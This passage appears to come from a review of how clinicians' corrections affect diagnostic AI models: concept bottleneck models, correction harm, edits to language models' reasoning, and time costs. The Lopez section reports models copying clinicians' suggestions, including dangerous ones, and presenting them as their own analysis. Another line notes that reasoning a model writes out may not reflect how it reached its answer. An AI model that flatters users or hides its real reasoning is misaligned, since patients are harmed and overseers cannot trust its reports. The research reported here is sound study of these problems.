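The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. Laguna and colleagues used a jointly trained concept bottleneck model, the kind most prone to leakage. Their task also suited corrections, because a list of the abnormalities in an x-ray nearly determines whether the x-ray is abnormal. The clinician might have many findings to correct, since the probe predicted them with an average AUC of only 0.744. The probe also shows what can be read from the classifier's internal values, but the classifier may not have used that information to reach its answer.

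## How a right correction can worsen the diagnosis

Sometimes a model reaches the right diagnosis because two of its errors cancel out. A clinician who corrects only one of them can then make the diagnosis wrong, even though the value she enters is right. Suppose another invented breast-ultrasound model has two findings. An irregular margin (A) counts towards cancer, and a parallel orientation (B), meaning that the lesion is wider than it is deep, counts against it:

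log-odds = −0.5 + 2A − 2B

The lesion is benign and has both features, but the encoder wrongly gives each a value of 0. The table shows what happens when a radiologist corrects one or both. The last column gives the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so lower is better.

| Finding corrected | Log-odds | Probability of malignancy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
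| Neither | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| A only | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.70 |
| B only | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The model is initially right that the lesion is probably benign. If the radiologist notices only that the margin is irregular and corrects that finding, the probability of cancer jumps to 0.82. Nothing on the screen shows her that a second error, about the lesion's orientation, had been offsetting the first. The diagnosis step works as intended, because a lesion with an irregular margin and no parallel orientation would be suspicious, but her patient's lesion is parallel.

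Other systems that combine several models can have the same problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make the whole system worse, for example when that model's errors used to offset another's. This could happen even after they retrained the models that used the improved output. A diagnosis step has less chance to adapt, because nobody retrains it after each correction.

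### Harm to one patient and harm on average

A right correction can also worsen a diagnosis when the model has no errors that cancel each other out. In the first worked example, correcting the margin raised the probability of cancer from 0.38 to 0.85. Suppose a radiologist makes that correction for 100 such lesions and 85 of them are cancer, as the new probability predicts. For the 15 benign lesions, the correction made the model's estimate less accurate.

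Some harm of this kind is unavoidable. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal model that starts with the best probability the image allows and updates it perfectly after each correction, and shows that corrections can still increase its loss for individual patients, but never its average loss. A rise in average loss therefore points to a fault in the model, but a rise for one patient may not.

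Corrections can fix many wrong answers but also make many right ones wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, in which the researchers used labels to raise the values of findings that were present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The corrections fixed 41.08% of the wrong answers and made 2.67% of the right ones wrong. For every 1,000 photographs, they fixed about 75 answers and made about 22 wrong.

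Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define correction harm as a change in the average:

correction harm = average loss after correcting a set of findings − average loss before

A positive result means the correction is harmful. The paper distinguishes the harm that remains after every finding is corrected from the harm of correcting only some of them, which it considers more likely in practice. In the invented example, correcting both findings does no harm, but correcting only A increases the loss by 1.23.

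### When the side channel depends on the error

A side channel can make even a complete correction harmful. Verghese and colleagues prove that a right correction can increase a model's error by any amount, even if the model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage.

The proof uses a small artificial model. Suppose it predicts a severity score equal to C + 3U, where C is a listed finding, U is a feature missing from the list, and each is either 0 or 1. The side channel stores only whether U differs from the encoder's value for C, and the diagnosis step can recover U from that and the encoder's value for C. In the case below, C and U are both 1, so the true score is 4, but the encoder has misread C as 0.

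| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Value entered for C | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Side channel | U differs from C | U differs from C |
| Value the diagnosis step works out for U | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| Predicted score | 3 | 1 |

The side channel still reflects the encoder's old value for C, so correcting C makes the diagnosis step get U wrong. This increases the score's error from 1 to 3. If the encoder gets C wrong in 10% of cases, correcting it every time raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. A larger weight on U would increase the harm.

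The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions are not enough to make a model correctable, because the result also depends on how the diagnosis step has learned to use its inputs.

### Partial corrections of bird images

Verghese and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species to study how trained models behave. They drew up 80 lists of 50 findings each, which varied in how much useful information they left out. For each list, they trained three versions of a model with a side channel of 32 unnamed values.

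The first version had ordinary joint training. The second also learned to minimise its error after the correction of every finding, the method that Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended. The third added a penalty for harmful steps. During training, the software took images with some findings already corrected, corrected one more at random, and calculated:

penalty = average over images of max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

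An increase in an image's loss adds to the penalty, while a decrease earns no reward.

The researchers then corrected the findings in the test images one at a time, in 512 random orders, and tracked the average loss. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 findings increased the loss by 0.0198. With training on fully corrected cases, correcting them all reduced the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss still rose above its starting value at some point. The penalty cut this share to 51.4%.

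These percentages overstate the problem. Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point exceeded its starting value by more than 0.00000001. The largest increase averaged 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. In similar bird models that Lai and colleagues trained, the average loss before correction was 0.739, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47.8% for the right species. An increase of 0.0054 would lower that to 47.5%. The loss for individual birds could still have risen much more.

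The penalty had little effect on accuracy. Before any corrections, all three versions identified about 78% of the birds. Corrections tended to do more harm when the list of findings left out more of the information needed to identify the species. This is a concern for medicine because lists of clinical findings are seldom complete.

The experiment does not show how often a clinician's corrections would do harm. Every correction came from the dataset's labels, and the random orders did not distinguish right findings from wrong ones. The participants studied by Bogani and colleagues were more selective. Verghese and colleagues note that random orders can create implausible combinations of findings, which may account for some of the harm.

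Other designs may avoid the problem on average. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models whose training limits leakage. Their accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of findings in random order. But an average over many orders can rise steadily even if some corrections lower accuracy in some of those orders.

### Less harm can mean less help

A model that ignores every correction does no correction harm at all, so low harm alone is a poor goal. Lai and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of corrections separately. For each correction, they recorded whether the loss rose or fell. Harm is the average of the rises, counting every fall as zero, and useful gain is the average of the falls, counting every rise as zero. It follows that:

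loss after correction = starting loss + harm − useful gain

For example, a correction might increase one patient's loss by 0.4 and reduce another's by 0.6. Averaged over both patients, the harm is 0.2 and the useful gain is 0.3, so the average loss falls by 0.1. Harm here includes every individual increase, whereas Verghese and colleagues measure the net change in the average.

Lai and colleagues applied this to breast ultrasound, using 250 images from a hospital and two public collections, BUSI647 and BUS-BRA. The models predicted six findings, including the margin, shape and orientation. Two experienced readers annotated these findings independently, and a senior reader settled their disagreements.

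The researchers compared two ways of training a model to handle partial corrections. Average-case training minimises the average loss over the possible corrections of each image. Worst-case training minimises the loss after the correction that leaves the model furthest from the right answer. They tested both models on every possible partial correction of the six findings. To isolate the response to corrections, they gave both the same starting probability, taken from the average-case model.

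The table shows the results for models trained and tested on images from the same source, in thousandths of a unit of loss.

| Images | Training | Harm | Useful gain | Net reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Average-case | 21.6 | 42.7 | 21.1 |
| Hospital | Worst-case | 13.5 | 25.4 | 11.9 |
| BUSI647 | Average-case | 55.3 | 112.9 | 57.6 |
| BUSI647 | Worst-case | 35.1 | 73.9 | 38.8 |
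| BUS-BRA | Average-case | 101.3 | 218.7 | 117.4 |
| BUS-BRA | Worst-case | 62.2 | 145.6 | 83.4 |

Partial corrections helped on average in every row, and the useful gain was about twice the harm. Worst-case training reduced the harm but reduced the useful gain by more, so the corrected predictions were worse. Lai and colleagues combined the sources in different ways and found the same pattern in all 21 comparisons. In one typical benign case, correcting the shape or the margin helped the model with worst-case training about half as much as it helped the other model. Correcting the calcifications harmed both equally.

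In a further test on the hospital images, the researchers corrected two findings in each case and chose between the two kinds of model by either lower harm or lower loss after correction. With the models chosen for low harm, correction changed the diagnosis from wrong to right in 1.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 0.5%. With those chosen for low loss, it changed the diagnosis from wrong to right in 3.2% and from right to wrong in 0.7%. Compared with choosing by loss, choosing by harm alone would have avoided about two wrong diagnoses caused by correction per 1,000 cases, but missed about 16 diagnoses that correction would have fixed.

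### What the ultrasound results leave open

The 21 comparisons reuse the same images and models, so they are not independent. Nine tested models on a source missing from their training data, where some of those models could barely tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Lai and colleagues also ran a related comparison on 146 BUS-BRA cases they had set aside. The result was in the same direction, but its margin of error included zero difference.

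The comparison is also artificial because both models were given the same starting probability. In use, each model would start from its own prediction, and before any correction the worst-case models were slightly better at ranking malignant cases above benign ones on all three sources. When each model started from its own prediction in the two-correction test on the hospital images, neither was clearly better. The study therefore shows that worst-case training weakened the useful response to corrections, but not that a hospital should always prefer the average-case model.

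The models were also poor at predicting findings. On BUS-BRA, they got the full description of the margin right in only 27% of cases, while always guessing the most common description would have been right in 60%. Corrections therefore had unusually large errors to fix. In cases where the average-case model got most of the findings right (about 88% on average), the two kinds of training showed no clear difference in loss. A model with a better encoder might lose little from worst-case training.

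As in the bird experiment, the corrections came from reference labels, and the researchers did not measure whether the new diagnoses would have changed anyone's care.

### Was the penalty on harmful steps worth it?

Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment with new lists of findings and confirmed the main result. The penalty reduced the share of harmful orders by 39.5 percentage points, almost the same as the original reduction. But for all 80 lists, the models with the penalty had a higher loss before correction, after partial correction and after full correction. The difference was about 0.011 each time.

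Harm is measured from each model's own starting loss, so a model can have lower harm and still make worse predictions. In an invented example, one model's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and another's from 0.56 to 0.61. The second model has half the harm but is worse both before and after the correction. The bird models followed this pattern. With the penalty, their loss was about 0.011 higher before any correction and about 0.007 higher at the points where partial corrections did most harm, so the measured harm fell by about 0.004.

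These increases in loss are as small as the harms were. A rise of 0.011 would lower a typical probability of 47.8% to about 47.2%, and more than half of the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted how confident the models were overall. Neither study gives a strong reason to choose or reject the penalty based on its results for birds. The rerun does show that a developer needs to report the loss itself as well as the harm.

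The penalty also made the models respond less to corrections. When Lai and colleagues held the starting predictions fixed, models trained with the penalty had 8.5% of the harm and 9.3% of the useful gain of models trained without it. Shrinking the effect of every correction in an ordinary model, typically to about 13% of its normal size, produced the same maximum harm as training with the penalty. Models adjusted this way had a lower loss than those trained with the penalty, both before and after correction.

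One possible reason is that the penalty applies to each image separately, so it counts harm that even an ideal model would do to some cases. In the models trained with the penalty, 83% of the penalty remaining on the training images came from corrections that reduced the average loss. Training may have weakened useful corrections to avoid increasing the loss on individual images.

A weaker penalty may be a reasonable compromise. At 3% of the original strength, it gave 28% of the reduction in harm with no clear change in the loss after partial corrections. Training on partially corrected images without any penalty did not reduce harm, but it lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.005 to 0.007. The lower loss is more useful than a low harm score because a clinician needs an accurate diagnosis after she edits.

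### Models that react too strongly

Some models respond too strongly to corrections, although shrinking every correction discards useful gain. For each of another 24 models trained on BUS-BRA, Lai and colleagues multiplied the change that each correction made to the log-odds by a single factor, and looked for the factor that gave the lowest loss. The median was 0.27, so a typical model predicted best when corrections had about a quarter of their normal effect. With that factor, correcting only A in the invented example at the start of this section would raise the probability of cancer from 0.38 to 0.51 instead of 0.82.

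They found the same problem in bird models without a side channel. When they corrected one finding at a time, the best factor was typically 0.41 after independent training and 0.16 after sequential training. After joint training it was 0, so these corrections increased the average loss however much the researchers weakened them. Some of these models were still improving when training stopped, so the exact figures may not hold for fully trained ones.

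The order of these results suggests a partial explanation, since only independent training prepares the diagnosis step for clean values of 0 or 1. This explanation would also fit the breast-ultrasound experiment by Bunnell and colleagues, in which minimal corrections worked better than maximal ones.

Software could soften corrections in the same way, but developers would have to fit the scaling factor for each model using cases with annotated findings, because the best factor varied 22-fold among the BUS-BRA models. Lai and colleagues used the scaling only to compare models and do not propose it for clinical use.

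## Correcting the written reasoning of language models

Some diagnostic tools use a language model that writes out its reasoning in sentences before it answers. A radiologist can correct one of those sentences as easily as she can move a slider. But the model then generates its answer from the edited text, and the correction may change that answer as she intended, have little effect or change it in a way she didn't intend.

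Suppose a model looks at a breast ultrasound and writes that the mass has a smooth margin, that a smooth margin suggests a harmless lesion, and that the lesion is therefore benign. A radiologist changes the first "smooth" to "jagged". The next sentence still mentions a smooth margin, so the text contradicts itself. The software could delete everything after her edit and have the model rewrite the rest, but the model might still write that the margin is jagged and the lesion looks benign.

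### Why an edit has no fixed weight

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It chooses each token according to probabilities that depend on everything before it. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, describe a model that reads brain scans in this way. Written out, their formula is:

P(text) = P(y₁ | I, Q) × P(y₂ | I, Q, y₁) × P(y₃ | I, Q, y₁, y₂) × …

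Here I is the image, Q is the question, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reasoning and the answer. A correction replaces some of these tokens, and the model then generates the ones that follow.

The image appears in every term, so the model can still use it when it writes the answer. In the language of concept bottleneck models, it has a side channel by design. If the model misread the margin the first time, it can misread it again after the radiologist has corrected the sentence. The sentences she left unchanged may also reflect the original mistake, much as leakage lets one finding carry information about the rest of the image.

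In the first invented breast-ultrasound model, the margin had a weight of 2.5, so anyone could calculate the effect of correcting it. The effect of editing a sentence in a language model's reasoning depends on the wording, the surrounding text and the image, and can only be found by running the model. The answer may not change, as in most of the skin-lesion cases in which Yang and colleagues had a language model regenerate its diagnosis.

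### Changing one detail at a time

Bhowal and Mahanta measured how often a model's answer follows an edit to its reasoning. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two medical models that read images and text, on questions about x-rays and other scans. The main results cover just over 500 questions for each model, nearly all of them yes/no.

Each model first wrote its reasoning and an answer. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the size of a finding or the side of the body it was on. The change had to lead a reader who saw only the text to a different answer. For example, if the model had written that the heart looked enlarged, the edit might say that it looked normal. The researchers then gave the edited text back to the model and checked whether its answer changed to match.

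One method replaced the model's own reasoning with the edited text, and the model continued from there as if it had written the text itself. The other methods put the text in the prompt under a label such as "Evidence" or "A senior radiologist's note". The table shows how often the model's answer followed the edit.

| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As its own words | 73.5% | 61.6% |
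| As evidence, with an instruction to use nothing else | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As evidence, without that instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

LLaVA-Med followed the edits more than twice as often when they replaced its own words as when they were presented as evidence. The difference was small for MedGemma. Neither model gave a senior radiologist's note more weight than unattributed evidence.

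These results suggest that a correction tool should overwrite the model's sentence instead of sending the model a message about it. Overwriting requires control over the text the model is continuing. The researchers had that control because anyone can download and run these two models. A hospital that uses a commercial model through a chat window may only be able to send messages.

Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact changed at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were mostly responding to the clinical content of the edits. But MedGemma's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.8% when it received its own unedited reasoning as evidence, so rereading alone can change an answer. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, always gives the same diagnosis if a clinician resubmits the same findings.

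The models also followed some kinds of edit more often than others. When the edits replaced their own words, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of those about whether a finding was present, and MedGemma followed 74.3%. They followed edits about left and right much less often, at 17.2% and 47.4%, although MedGemma followed edits about density and location even less. When the edits were presented as evidence, both models followed those about left and right least often, at 3.4% and 26.3%. A radiologist who changed the location of a mass from the left lung to the right might therefore see no change in the answer, and confusing the two sides can lead to treatment on the wrong one.

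The left-right results come from only 29 edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. GPT-4o-mini labeled each edit with the answer it implied, and no radiologist checked the labels. If a label was wrong, a model that responded sensibly to the edit would appear to have ignored it.

### Following an edit can be a mistake

A high rate of following edits is good only if the edits are right, and many of these were wrong. MedGemma had usually answered correctly before the edit, so changing the key detail tended to introduce an error. When MedGemma was given the edits as evidence and told to use nothing else, 172 of its 374 right answers (46%) became wrong and 46 of its 147 wrong answers (31%) became right. These rates show no sign that it followed helpful edits more often than harmful ones. The comparison is rough because it includes questions where the edit did not call for a different answer.

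The instruction had also told the models to ignore the image, so they had little reason to check an edit against it. The image still had some influence. When the researchers replaced it with a plain grey picture, the share of edits MedGemma followed rose from 55.9% to 68.3%. The real image had apparently kept MedGemma from accepting some edits, as one would expect from a side channel.

Both models are small and old by current standards, and their written reasoning was short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. Changing the main detail in an 11-word explanation comes close to changing the answer itself, so editing one finding in a long explanation might have less effect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If a model works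 out its answer without writing down the steps, a clinician could correct a sentence that had little effect on that answer.

### Supplying the right reasoning

Le-Duc and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model correct reasoning. Three doctors annotated brain scans of people with no, mild or moderate dementia. They marked the important regions, described any shrinkage or widening, graded it on standard scales and recorded the diagnosis. The researchers then trained ExGra-Med, a medical model, to write out the same four steps in order.

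On new scans, ExGra-Med got 60.4% of the diagnoses right by itself. Giving it the correct regions added about two percentage points, and also giving it the doctors' descriptions raised its accuracy to 99%.

The model's training helps explain this large gain. It learned to predict each step from the doctors' versions of the earlier steps, never from its own. This prepares it for clean corrections, as independent training does for a concept bottleneck model. Bhowal and Mahanta used LLaVA-Med and MedGemma without any such training on the test questions.

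The descriptions probably also nearly gave away the diagnosis, as the reference findings did in the sparrow experiment. The original dataset included a diagnosis for each patient, which may have influenced what the doctors wrote if they could see it. The 1,542 test images came from only nine patients, so 99% is a poor guide to how the model would do with many new patients.

This oracle correction covered the whole description, whereas a clinician would usually change a word or two. To get the same benefit, she might have to describe the scan herself, which is much of the diagnostic work.

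Correcting the regions produced only a small gain, even though the model was bad at finding them. Its regions overlapped with the doctors' by only about 25% on average, where 100% is a perfect match. The researchers had supplied the correct regions as coordinates in the text, and the model seems to have made little use of them. When they highlighted the correct regions on the image instead, accuracy was 73%, compared with 62% for coordinates. A clinician may do better to correct an error of location by marking the scan than by editing the text.

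### When the model copies the clinician

A model can also follow a clinician too readily. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examines a closely related problem, in which a model incorporates a clinician's suggestions and presents them as its own analysis.

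Researchers tested 21 variants of eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each variant listed the most likely diagnoses and recommended next steps under three conditions: with the case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps added, and with misleading input added. The misleading input left out the right diagnosis and proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The researchers told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

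On average, expert input raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by 5.4. The effects differed widely between models. Misleading input lowered the share by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, one of the older models, but had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro.

The 20.4-point gain overstates how much the expert improved the models' reasoning, because the expert's list always contained the right diagnosis. A program that copied the list without reading the case would score 100%. If a model working alone listed the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 cases, then copied the expert's list in 20 of the other 30, its score would rise by 20 points without any better reasoning.

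The models moved towards the clinician's list. Typically, 65.8% of answers included at least three of the expert's diagnoses without the expert's input, and 93.5% did with it. Lopez and colleagues say that their design cannot separate copying from better reasoning. With expert input, every variant also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, which takes more than adding names to a list. But choosing from a short list that is certain to contain the answer is much easier than finding the answer, and in practice a clinician's list may omit it.

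The 5.4-point loss may understate the danger of wrong input. The misleading clinician never mentioned the right diagnosis, even to argue against it, so a model that would have listed that diagnosis anyway could avoid any loss by keeping it.

A clinician may find it hard to detect when a model is copying her. If she types in her suspicion and the model lists the same disease, she may take this as a second opinion when the model has only repeated hers. For models that follow clinicians closely, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before entering any clinical reasoning. She could then see whether her input changed it. This reverses the arrangement in which the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's output. A hospital could use both by having the clinician and the model record their answers separately.

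The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. Of the steps they thought could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in its 20 runs on the case.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding a statement to the input that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. With this statement, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all listed the right diagnosis about as often or more often with misleading input as they did alone, and they kept the gain from expert input. This is similar to entering 0.7 instead of 1 for an irregular margin, except that no formula determines how much less weight the model will give the clinician's view.

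### Persuading a model that disagrees

To study disagreements between clinicians and models, Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose one diagnosis from its list, then presented a clinician's argument for a different one. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Accepted the right diagnosis | Accepted a wrong diagnosis |
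|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |

GPT-4o accepted almost every argument, correct or not. GPT-5 with extended reasoning, which has the model work through the problem at greater length before answering, rejected most of the wrong arguments but also nearly three-quarters of the correct ones.

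Which behaviour is best depends on how often the clinician is right. Let p be the share of disagreements in which she is right, and assume that the model is right in the rest. If a is the rate at which the model accepts right corrections and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, then:

share right after the argument = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The next table applies this formula to the three models.

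| Clinician is right in | GPT-4o | GPT-5 without extended reasoning | GPT-5 with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of disagreements | 32% | 64% | 74% |
| 60% | 61% | 74% | 53% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% | 33% |

Each model performs best in one row. GPT-4o's results nearly match the clinician's own, so it adds almost nothing to her judgement after the argument. When the clinician is right 60% of the time, GPT-5 without extended reasoning does better than either the model or the clinician alone, because it accepts right corrections more readily than wrong ones.

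The acceptance rates would differ in practice because the researchers wrote short, polished arguments and used the most plausible wrong diagnoses they could find. Less plausible diagnoses were less persuasive in 20 of the 21 variants, though GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of the least plausible ones.

A clinician who edits a finding usually gives no reasons, and models differ in how they respond to unexplained corrections. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician explained why it was wrong and 16.5% of the time when she only said that it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more often without an explanation (73.9%) than with one (42.9%). A hospital would have to test the model it plans to use on the kind of corrections its clinicians will make.

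### What happens after the error is fixed

In hospital care, a correction can affect decisions made days later. In the staged cases that Chen and colleagues replayed to AI systems, specific corrections resolved 73.6% of first errors, about three times as many as rejections alone. Corrections in ordinary prose worked about as well as those under fixed headings, so clinicians would not need a special form.

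Fixing the error often did not make the later decisions safe. The table shows what happened in the cases after a specific correction. The third figure is the remainder after subtracting the others.

| Outcome after a specific correction | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Fixed, with acceptable next decision and no new unsafe one | 39.6% |
| Fixed, but followed by a new potentially unsafe decision | 21.4% |
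| Fixed, but the next decision was still not acceptable | 12.6% |
| Not fixed | 26.4% |

New potentially unsafe decisions followed 30.2% of specific corrections and 19.7% of bare rejections, including cases where the original error remained. But specific corrections led to safer care overall. After a specific correction, the system fixed the error, made an acceptable next decision and avoided new unsafe decisions in 39.6% of cases. After a bare rejection, it did the first two in only 15.0% of cases, so the share that met all three conditions can't have been higher.

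Reviewers judged that the corrections themselves seldom contained a risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that some became outdated. For example, a doctor might tell the system to start a blood thinner for a suspected clot. If a scan the next day shows bleeding, the system should reconsider, but it may still follow the earlier correction.

That probably explains only part of the difference. Claims that the latest evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after specific corrections and 13% after bare rejections. Multiplied by the overall rates, those shares are roughly 6 and 3 percentage points, so unsupported claims account for about 4 points of the 10.5-point gap. Some of the rest may be chance, since the gap's margin of error runs from 1.9 to 19.1 points.

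The ratings of harm are uncertain too. In a pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds judged whether the same 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm. Their agreement score was 0.16, not much better than chance.

The 73.6% figure also has the same weakness as the gain from expert input in the study by Lopez and colleagues. Each specific correction stated the right action, so a system could fix the error by copying that action. Later decisions better test whether the system used the correction sensibly, because the correction didn't spell all of them out.

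### A tool with editable reasoning

*DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets physicians edit a language model's reasoning. DiagLink interviews the patient by text chat and proposes three diagnoses, using GPT-4.1 and a medical knowledge graph, which is a database of links between diseases, symptoms and drugs. The physician sees the reasoning steps and suggested treatment, and can change, add or remove items.

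Editing a step does not appear to make DiagLink recompute the diagnosis. The physician chooses the final diagnosis herself, and the software turns the approved diagnosis and plan into an explanation for the patient. Her edits can therefore improve the record and the plan, but they are not corrections in the sense used for concept bottleneck models, where the model recomputes its prediction from the corrected concepts.

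Editing the knowledge graph does affect DiagLink's later suggestions. When a disease is missing or its entry is out of date, GPT-4.1 drafts a description, an expert corrects it, and the software adds the resulting links to the graph. To find candidate diseases, the system gives each disease a score:

score = sum over the patient's symptoms of 1 / (number of links between the disease and the symptom)

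If an expert adds a direct link between a disease and a symptom that were three links apart, that symptom's contribution rises from 1/3 to 1. GPT-4.1 then produces the final ranking, so the edit's full effect is still unpredictable. One such edit can help with many later patients, but if it is wrong, it can cause errors for all of them.

Zhou and colleagues tested DiagLink with 12 physicians and 12 volunteers who played patients. Each physician saw three patients, one using DiagLink and the others using two comparison systems. The basic comparison system had a patient chat, a knowledge graph viewer and a language model the physician could question. The other was DiagLink with its predicted diagnoses hidden until the physician had committed to a diagnosis.

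| | Basic system | DiagLink | DiagLink, predictions hidden at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Correct diagnosis in top three | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Average time | 18.6 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

The physicians also rated their workload at 6.75 with DiagLink and 12.46 with the basic system, on a scale up to 20. The savings in time and effort probably came mostly from DiagLink having already collected the history, rather than from editing. With the basic system, the physician had to interview the patient herself by typing. The differences in accuracy amount to two or three cases and could easily be due to chance.

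Zhou and colleagues conclude that showing the predictions first did not noticeably anchor the physicians' judgement. But twelve cases are too few to rule out anchoring, and the physicians did slightly better when the predictions came later. In the one case where a physician using DiagLink missed the diagnosis, the patient had lung scarring from a drug she took to prevent urinary infections, and she couldn't remember the drug's name. DiagLink suggested three other lung diseases, and the physician submitted the same three.

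The experiment could not show whether editing the reasoning helped, because both versions of DiagLink allowed it and the basic system differed from them in many other ways.

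## What correcting costs and which findings to correct

To correct a model's findings, a radiologist has to inspect them, decide whether the ones she doubts are wrong, enter each change and reread the new diagnosis. For one case, the time adds up roughly as follows:

time = findings inspected × time to inspect one + findings doubted × time to decide + changes × time to enter one + time to reread the diagnosis

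Studies of concept bottleneck models mostly count corrections instead of measuring how long they take, and a count doesn't show which of these terms is largest. Better evidence on time comes from related tasks in which doctors check or edit something a computer has filled in.

### How long checking takes

The closest of these tasks involves medical records instead of images. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela et al., 2025) describes Cancer Copilot, a tool from the company Color Health that works out which tests a newly diagnosed cancer patient still needs. A language model answers yes, no or unknown to a fixed list of questions about the patient's record, such as whether the lymph nodes contain cancer. Logical rules then turn the answers into recommended tests. A doctor can correct any answer before the rules run, much as a radiologist corrects a finding.

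One primary care physician, employed by the company, reviewed 200 runs of the tool on the records of 100 patients. The physician changed 260 of 12,532 answers, or 2.1%. Al-Dajani and colleagues classed these changes as real corrections (1.3% of all answers), fixes for oddities in the study's data (0.7%) and the physician's own mistakes (0.1%).

The median review took 2.3 minutes for colon cancer, with about 36 answers per run, and 5.2 minutes for breast cancer, with about 89. The physician therefore had between three and four seconds per answer for inspecting, deciding and entering. Inspecting probably took most of that time, because the physician made only about one change per run. If the medians are close to the averages, the physician spent about four and a half minutes on review per real correction.

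Al-Dajani and colleagues call these times "directional" because the physician was reviewing old records outside a clinic. They also counted only the changes the physician made, so they counted any wrong answer the physician overlooked as right. A faster, more careless review would have made the tool look both quicker and more accurate.

The physician spent another 2.1 minutes rereading the recommended tests and changed 4.5% of them. In about two-fifths of the valid changes, the rules had worked as written but the physician disagreed with the outcome, so correcting an answer could not have helped.

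Another study comes closer to isolating the time spent entering information. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reads a doctor's note and suggests entries for the patient's list of diagnoses. Five doctors took an average of 132.3 seconds to enter ten diagnoses by searching a menu, and 14.4 seconds to confirm ten suggested ones.

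The researchers designed that test to show the largest possible saving. The invented notes used official disease names, which the software could easily recognise, so the doctors had little reason to look for errors. When the software read the ordinary prose of real discharge summaries, about 35% of the diagnoses it suggested were wrong. Doctors who spent 1.4 seconds on each suggestion would probably accept many mistakes.

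Editing text takes longer. In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) gave five chest radiologists the written findings from 60 CT reports, each with an impression, the short conclusion of a report. The radiologists spent an average of 18.3 seconds editing an impression drafted by a model and 12.2 seconds editing one written by a radiologist. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), although they changed more words in the model's drafts (12.3 against 5.7). Since impressions written by a radiologist also took time to edit, part of the time went on reading and personal taste.

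The radiologists in that study did not see the scans, so the times don't include comparing a finding with an image, which can take much longer. In the American heart-ultrasound trial, cardiologists who had the images took a median of 54 seconds to review a single measurement that began with an AI tracing.

Entering a correction also takes longer when the right value is not on the menu. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified the changes in 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. AI had drafted the notes from recordings of consultations. A passage could fall into more than one category.

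| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| How certain the note sounded | 4.1% |

Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so these figures don't show how often a draft needs editing. But many of the changes added detail. In one example, "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy", a kind of change that a two-position switch cannot record.

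### Choosing what to check

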